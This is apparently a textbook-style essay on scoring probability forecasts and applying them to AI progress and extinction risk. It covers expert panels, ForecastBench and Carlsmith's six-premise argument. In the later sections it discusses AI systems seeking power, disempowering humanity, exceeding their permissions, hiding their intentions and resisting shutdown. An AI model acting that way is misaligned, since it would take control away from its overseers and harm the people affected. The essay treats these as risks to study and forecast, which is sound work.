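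A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

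## How probability forecasts are scored

Researchers can predict AI progress by extending a trend line or by asking people for probabilities. They can then test these degrees of belief by comparing them with what happens. Two researchers whose probabilities are each consistent can still disagree, but the outcomes of many questions can show whose probabilities are better.

One outcome is rarely enough to judge a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% probability and it happens, her forecast may still have been reasonable. If she gives a 30% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events and 60 of them happen, her forecasts were too low. She is calibrated if events she gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on.

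### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let q be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − o)². The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers minimise the same penalty when they train a language model on text. For both scores, lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

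The forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18.0% in August 2024. Its professional forecasters gave this a 6% probability and its AI models gave it 62%. The rate was above 18.0%, so the professionals' Brier score was 0.94² = 0.88 and the models' was 0.38² = 0.14. Their logarithmic scores were 2.81 and 0.48.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. She expects a Brier score of

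p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so she gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. Statisticians call such scoring rules proper. The logarithmic score is also proper, because a dishonest report adds the KL divergence between her belief and her report to the expected score. The plain distance between q and o is not proper. If she believes 70%, she expects a distance of 0.42 if she reports 70% but only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so this rule encourages her to exaggerate.

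### Calibration and telling cases apart

Two hypothetical forecasters answer the same five questions. One is calibrated but vague and says 60% every time. The other is sharp and overconfident and says only 99% or 1%.

| Question | Did it happen? | Vague forecaster | Brier score | Sharp forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 99% | 0.0001 |
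| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 1% | 0.9801 |
| 4 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Average Brier score | | | 0.240 | | 0.196 |
| Average logarithmic score | | | 0.67 | | 0.93 |

The sharp forecaster has the better Brier score but the worse logarithmic score. Her one bad mistake gets a Brier score of almost 1, which is the maximum, but the logarithmic score has no maximum. If she had said 0% on question 3, her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

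To see where the Brier scores come from, we can group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let ō be the share of all events that happened, and oₖ the share that happened among the nₖ forecasts (out of N) that gave probability qₖ. Then

average Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − oₖ)²

The first term is the score for always stating the overall frequency, here 0.24. The second is the improvement from telling cases apart, and the third is the penalty for poor calibration. The vague forecaster has 0 for both. The sharp forecaster has an improvement of 0.107 and a penalty of 0.063, so the score is 0.24 − 0.107 + 0.063 = 0.196.

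Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. The sharp forecaster was on the right side of 50% on four questions out of five. Replacing her 99% with 80% and her 1% with 20% would improve her Brier score to 0.16 and her logarithmic score to 0.50, better than the vague forecaster on both. No such adjustment could help the vague forecaster, because she gives the same answer to every question. Five questions are also too few to establish that the vague forecaster is calibrated. Exactly three of the five events would happen 35% of the time if each had a true probability of 60%, and 23% of the time if each had a true probability of 40%.

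Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, are unusually good at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

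### A panel of experts on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts about AI roughly every month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy.

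The experts who answer are not a random sample. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the Institute's recruitment lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long interested in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that the results hardly changed, though weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

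For most quantities, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The Institute resolves some questions from published data and others from what the panelists will say later. For example, it asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute changed the wording after readers objected.

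The two readings can differ a lot. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance that 90% of the panel will say "rapid" and a 75% chance that 10% will. Her best answer would be the mean, 30%, if the Institute scored her by squared error, and the median, 10%, if it used absolute error. Either way, she would be forecasting the panel's answers rather than giving her own probability of rapid progress.

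### How the forecasts have turned out

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a higher figure for the benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025.

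A reader's comment on the Institute's post points out that 33% was only 5 problems out of 15. The 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 15% to 58%, so the score is a poor measure of GPT-5.2's ability. The forecast was still poor, because the question was about the highest score any model would get. When many models attempt 15 problems, luck tends to raise the highest score, and forecasters should have allowed for this.

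The panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

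METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too unreliable to show whether the panel's medians were too low, but the medians look low even without them. METR estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the 80% horizon doubled at that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months.

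Todd lists similar misses. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, but Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

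*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey of forecasts for 2025. AI improved faster on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, than respondents as a group had expected, while public concern about AI grew more slowly than they had expected.

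### What a run of misses shows

A calibrated forecaster's medians are too low half the time, so a low median is not a mistake in itself. Outcomes should land above her 75th percentile one time in four. Suppose ten in a row land above some forecaster's 75th percentile. If the questions were independent, this would happen to a calibrated forecaster about once in a million times, and we could safely conclude that this forecaster was badly calibrated. If all ten outcomes depended entirely on the general pace of AI progress, it would happen to a calibrated forecaster one time in four.

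Real questions about AI lie between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.6 between outcomes, the design effect for ten questions is 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4, so the ten provide about as much information as one or two independent questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts therefore see the recent misses as one large correlated failure and expect forecasters to do better later. Others suspect the forecasting method, because good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which may work badly in a field that keeps departing from its history.

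A second period of misses helps decide between these explanations. Suppose AI progress exceeds a forecaster's 75th percentile 60% of the time if she is biased towards slow progress, and 25% of the time if she is calibrated. One such period then has a likelihood ratio of 2.4 and raises the probability of bias from 50% to 71%. A second, independent one raises it to 85%. The Institute had already found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. Forecasters who knew about those errors could have corrected for them, so repeating them is fairly good evidence of bias.

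Someone who always predicts fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast, and a few years of correlated results can't distinguish this habit from insight. The success of the people who predicted faster progress therefore isn't evidence that they were more skilled. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and found that superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well, so the superforecasters' misses don't show that they are worse than specialists.

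### Combining forecasts

There are several ways to combine many forecasts into one. The mean and the median are the simplest. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the same as averaging the log odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The table applies all three to five forecasts, then changes the lowest from 2% to 0.01%:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
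|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.4% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.0% | 10% | 4.5% |

One person's extreme confidence has little effect on the mean here and none on the median, but it cuts the geometric mean by more than half. A single forecast of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, which is reasonable if that person knows something decisive but dangerous if she was careless. If each person's probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes add up to 1, the means of those probabilities do too, so Murphy and colleagues use the mean for questions about scenarios.

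The mean forecast's Brier score is also never worse than the average of its contributors' scores, and the difference equals the variance of their forecasts. If the event in the first row happens, the five people's scores average 0.695 and the mean forecast scores 0.650.

All three methods can produce forecasts that are too cautious when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50% and each sees independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each forecasts 80%, so every average of the two is also 80%. Someone who saw both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both people had seen the same evidence, 80% would be correct. Anyone combining forecasts therefore has to judge how much information the forecasters share.

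A combined figure also hides disagreement. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, but the middle half of the panel's combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Across all such questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to differences between experts.

### AI models as forecasters

The same scores apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its average Brier score is 0.25, no better than if it had assigned 50% every time. Assigning 70% would have given it 0.21. Faulty answer keys, like τ-bench's, can distort these scores. So can answers leaked into the training data, which can't happen with questions about the future.

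The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of people. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster would get these scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 68% or 72%, respectively.

By July 2026, the gap had closed enough for the Forecasting Research Institute to announce that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports one-sided p-values between 0.14 and 0.41 for the hypothesis that the two groups are equally accurate. Failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't prove it. The Institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it relies on a statistical extrapolation to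 compare them with newer AI forecasts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the 2025 results said the benchmark is unfair to the AI, because it compares one AI forecast with the median of many people's forecasts.

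Copying market prices is a more serious problem. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price acts as a probability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found after correcting for 527 tests that by August no entrant had clearly beaten the prices it was given, and neither had the superforecasters. A good score on these questions may therefore show only that a system can copy the market price.

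Results from live tournaments are harder to dismiss. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models might overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Winning a large tournament also usually takes some luck.

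AI forecasters, like human ones, have difficulty predicting developments in AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September. If mathematicians confirm it and the question resolves as "yes", the 5% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90. Astral Codex Ten also notes that researchers have yet to show how well AI systems forecast over decades, or how well they predict what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Scores accumulate fastest on questions that resolve within months. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that setting a deadline and waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction.

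## Whether an unprecedented catastrophe can be given a probability

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the probability above 10% within the next decade. According to GDN Online, he considered the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

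Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Gaydio reports that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

People call the probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom), and their estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20% but calls any such number a wild guess. These people may not be estimating the same thing, because some use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation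 or the loss of human control over society.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using extinction probabilities in public policy. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments. But a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a probability is only as reliable as the method that produced it. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement.

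Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. No class is uniquely correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of class might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

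The choice of reference class can change the answer by several powers of ten. If mammal species last a million years on average, a species has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out in any decade. Another class might be 20 technologies that experts once feared would end humanity. None of them did, which gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the chance that the next one will. Even this record is selected evidence, because nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone. The closest cases we have are incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions. A long record of these could help us estimate how often control fails, but would be much less useful for estimating how often a failure grows until nobody can stop it.

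Scientists can use well-supported theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones. Scientists can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than those about asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control. A theory of loss of control would deserve more trust if it had correctly predicted smaller failures before they happened.

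That leaves judgement, which a forecaster can normally defend with her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show who is good at judging very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

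The problem is easier than this suggests if both forecasters answer the same questions, because most of the luck then cancels out, as it does when two models take the same test. A similar calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 100,000 questions, of which only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. A simple count can also reveal overestimates. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% probability and none of them happens, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on their average probability, so her estimates were probably too high. Researchers could therefore measure skill at judging fairly rare events, although telling one in a million from one in ten million would take millions of cases. The main problem with track records is again the missing reference class, because researchers still couldn't show that a forecaster who is good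 at predicting, say, rare bank failures is also good at predicting extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Researchers running a survey could reduce this bias by choosing people at random and paying them enough that nearly all answer, but this couldn't correct a belief that a whole profession wrongly shares.

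Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation, since people often make predictions as small talk or to get attention. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

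### Why Bayesians still want a number

A Bayesian would reply that a government takes a view of the risk even if it declines to state one. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that our actions often express bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. Choices also count as evidence of belief in the betting argument for Bayesian probability.

Suppose a safety programme costs £8 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the government normally pays up to £2 million to save a life. With 8.2 billion people alive and an extinction probability of p, the programme saves 820 million × p lives in expectation. It is worth the money if

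820 million × p × £2 million > £8 billion

which means p must be above about 1 in 200,000. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the programme is acting as though p is lower than that. The decision reveals only which side of the threshold the government's belief is on, so it implies a bound on the probability rather than a precise value.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same kind of reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save about 820,000. The result depends on how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue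 for any particular view of the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare expected-value calculations about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If we count everyone who might ever live, almost any probability of extinction outweighs every other concern. Even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk of billions of deaths could justify stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it very unwise to base such a decision on a probability estimated without any method.

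The calculation is at least as sensitive to the assumed effect of the policy. If the £8 billion programme has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the reduction were certain. At 50% each, the expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if the estimates are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about that either. The objection is fair. Experiments could settle part of the question, for example by measuring how much a required safeguard reduces the rate at which agents exceed their permissions.

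Another reader pointed out that p(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do. Someone may have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to regulate AI well. Similarly, if we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect them. To evaluate a policy, a government needs to know the probability of catastrophe with the policy and without it.

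Carlsmith also favors numbers because they make disagreements easier to see than phrases such as "significant risk" do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimistic, and cite it as evidence that people interpret the same numbers very differently. But without the number, it would have been harder to notice that they and Khan meant different things by "techno-optimistic".

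### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the risk into steps that people can dispute one by one. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. A permanent loss of control could therefore count even if nobody died.

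He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The other two columns follow from the product rule:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Probability that all premises so far are true | Probability of catastrophe once they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
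| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

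The total is about 5%. The last column also shows which events should change the forecast. If misaligned systems caused a trillion dollars of damage and this also confirmed the first three premises, the probability of catastrophe would rise to 38% on Carlsmith's figures.

Each of the six figures is a judgement. For example, Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to warn people in time. Dividing the forecast into steps makes it easier to criticise but adds no data, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to each step.

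Small changes at each step can change the total a lot. Raising every figure by 10 percentage points (and the last one to 100%) brings the total to 12.7%, and lowering them all by 10 points brings it to 1.6%. When Carlsmith used his own low and high estimates, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also says that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

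### Whether long chains give totals that are too low

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the form of Carlsmith's argument pushed the answer down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. The total then ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. His own quick figures gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

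Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct if each probability takes full account of the earlier steps, but people find it hard to account for them when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% probability, and otherwise each has a 10% probability. Each step on its own then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The true probability of all six is (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) / 2, or about 27%. After five steps have happened, we can be almost sure that governments and companies are handling AI badly, so the sixth step has a probability of about 90% instead of 50%.

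Carlsmith replied that some arguments need many steps. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He had also tried a version of his own argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the result was again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he chose the new probabilities after getting used to the old ones and tried to keep the two sets consistent.

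Soares also showed that a chain can raise the estimated probability of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offered these figures only as an illustration, and Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three conditions. An experiment could test whether the format affects the answer by randomly assigning forecasters to a three-step chain, a six-step chain or a chain for survival, then checking whether the groups' average totals differ greatly.

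A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound because, for example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to seize control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a risk of about 6% for loss of control and 12% for all AGI-related catastrophes, assuming that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, by 2070. The 6% is close to Carlsmith's 8%, which assumes his first premise is true, but agreement between two sets of judgements doesn't show that either is right.

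In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. This roughly doubled the original odds, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 would. He left the original six figures in place, so readers can't tell which ones he would change. In his replies to Soares, he said he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to full disempowerment than he had assumed. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10%.

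### What surveys and a tournament found

Experts give very different probabilities in surveys. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) cites a study in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. The writer Richard Hanania describes a 2022 chart of experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100, which ran from 0.1% to 100% and were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they had been spread exactly evenly, the median would have been about 3% and the mean about 14%, so the summary figure depends on which of the two is used. In a survey from December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the middle half ran from 1% to 25%, but the question covered extreme disempowerment as well as extinction.

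In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. It gave these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
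| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The odds implied by the two medians differ by a factor of eight, and more evidence might not remove this gap. If both groups agree that new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of extinction, Bayes' theorem multiplies both odds by 10. The experts' median rises from 3% to 24% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 3.7%, but the odds still differ by a factor of eight.

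Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters had little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs. Alternatively, the groups may have had plenty of evidence but interpreted it differently, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview. To find out which explanation is right, organisers could ask each group in advance how probable certain events in the next few years would be if extinction is a serious danger, and how probable they would be if it isn't. This would either produce evidence for one view or the other, or show that the groups had never disagreed about anything observable before the catastrophe.

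If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, because past research found that subject experts forecast less well. The tournament's own near-term questions don't support this choice, since the two groups were about equally accurate on them. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 for the answers to the long-term questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. If a future tournament does the same, participants could do well by staying close to the published medians, so closer agreement wouldn't necessarily mean that the forecasts had improved.

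### Ranges of probabilities

One compromise is to use a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single number. This suits people whose highest buying price for a bet is below their lowest selling price. A cautious rule is to adopt a policy only if it is expected to do more good than harm at every probability in the range.

Suppose the range runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. The £8 billion programme passes easily, because its threshold is 1 in 200,000. A stricter policy might halve the risk but sacrifice benefits worth as much as saving 80 million lives. Its threshold is about 2%, which is inside the range, so the rule doesn't settle whether to adopt it, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each estimate. One of Hanania's readers argues that policy should be very similar whether the probability of extinction is 2% or 17%. This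 is true for any policy whose threshold is well below 2% or well above 17%.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The second condition excludes any policy that has downsides and whose only benefit is to prevent extinction, even if other estimates of the risk are high. The reader who questioned their confidence asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

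Researchers can update a range of probabilities by applying Bayes' theorem to every probability in it. But a range from 0% to 100% would never narrow, because no evidence can move either end. To learn from evidence, researchers need to start with a range that excludes those extremes.

Another approach gives different weights to the probabilities in the range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applies it to a chain of conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's. His best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He warns that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several powers of ten.

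The mean is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.3%. The high-risk case accounts for 99.9% of the expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that uncertain forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range, and count this as a reason to think estimates are inflated. But in this example an honest forecaster would report the mean of 5%, which is also much closer to the high end on a logarithmic scale.

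### Forecasting smaller harms

Another compromise is to forecast disasters that would leave survivors to count the losses. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, is part of a new project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Harford explains that the project's AI forecasters predict whether AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

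These forecasts conflict with Hubinger's, because anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of the population. Waiting would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose that, for the same decade, the AI forecasters gave such a disaster a 1% probability and he gave it at least 10%. Ten years without one would multiply the odds in favour of their view by only about 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. The smaller losses should happen more often, so they would provide more evidence about whose forecasts are better.

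Extrapolating from small losses to large ones is much harder. Suppose AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. If disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare, one that kills at least 800 million people would happen about once in 8 million years. If they are only about three times as rare, it would happen about once in 9,000 years. We could not reliably tell from a short record which pattern holds for the largest disasters.

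The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe only today's technology. A small asteroid and one ten times larger follow the same physics, but a much more capable AI system might hide its intentions or resist attempts to stop it, which would break the trend.

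Small incidents can still provide evidence about particular premises. Carlsmith's third premise becomes more probable if increasingly capable agents keep trying to gain access or resources that nobody gave them, despite serious efforts to train this behaviour out. It becomes less probable if developers reliably eliminate the behaviour, including in tests that the agents can't recognise as tests. Lowering the premise's probability from 40% to 10% would cut his original total from 5.1% to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% would double the total to 10%.

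## How much to learn, and from which textbooks and courses

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check Carlsmith's total of 5%, but understanding the extreme value theory used to forecast rare failures takes a good university course. Researchers disagree about how much of this mathematics people should learn before they start work in AI safety. Some recommend learning a few basics and starting experiments within weeks. Others think the hardest problems need new theory, which takes years of mathematical training to produce.

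### The case for starting quickly

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith write that newcomers greatly overestimate the skills they need. For probability, they list only random variables, expected value, standard deviation, the normal distribution, log-likelihood, estimation and the central limit theorem.

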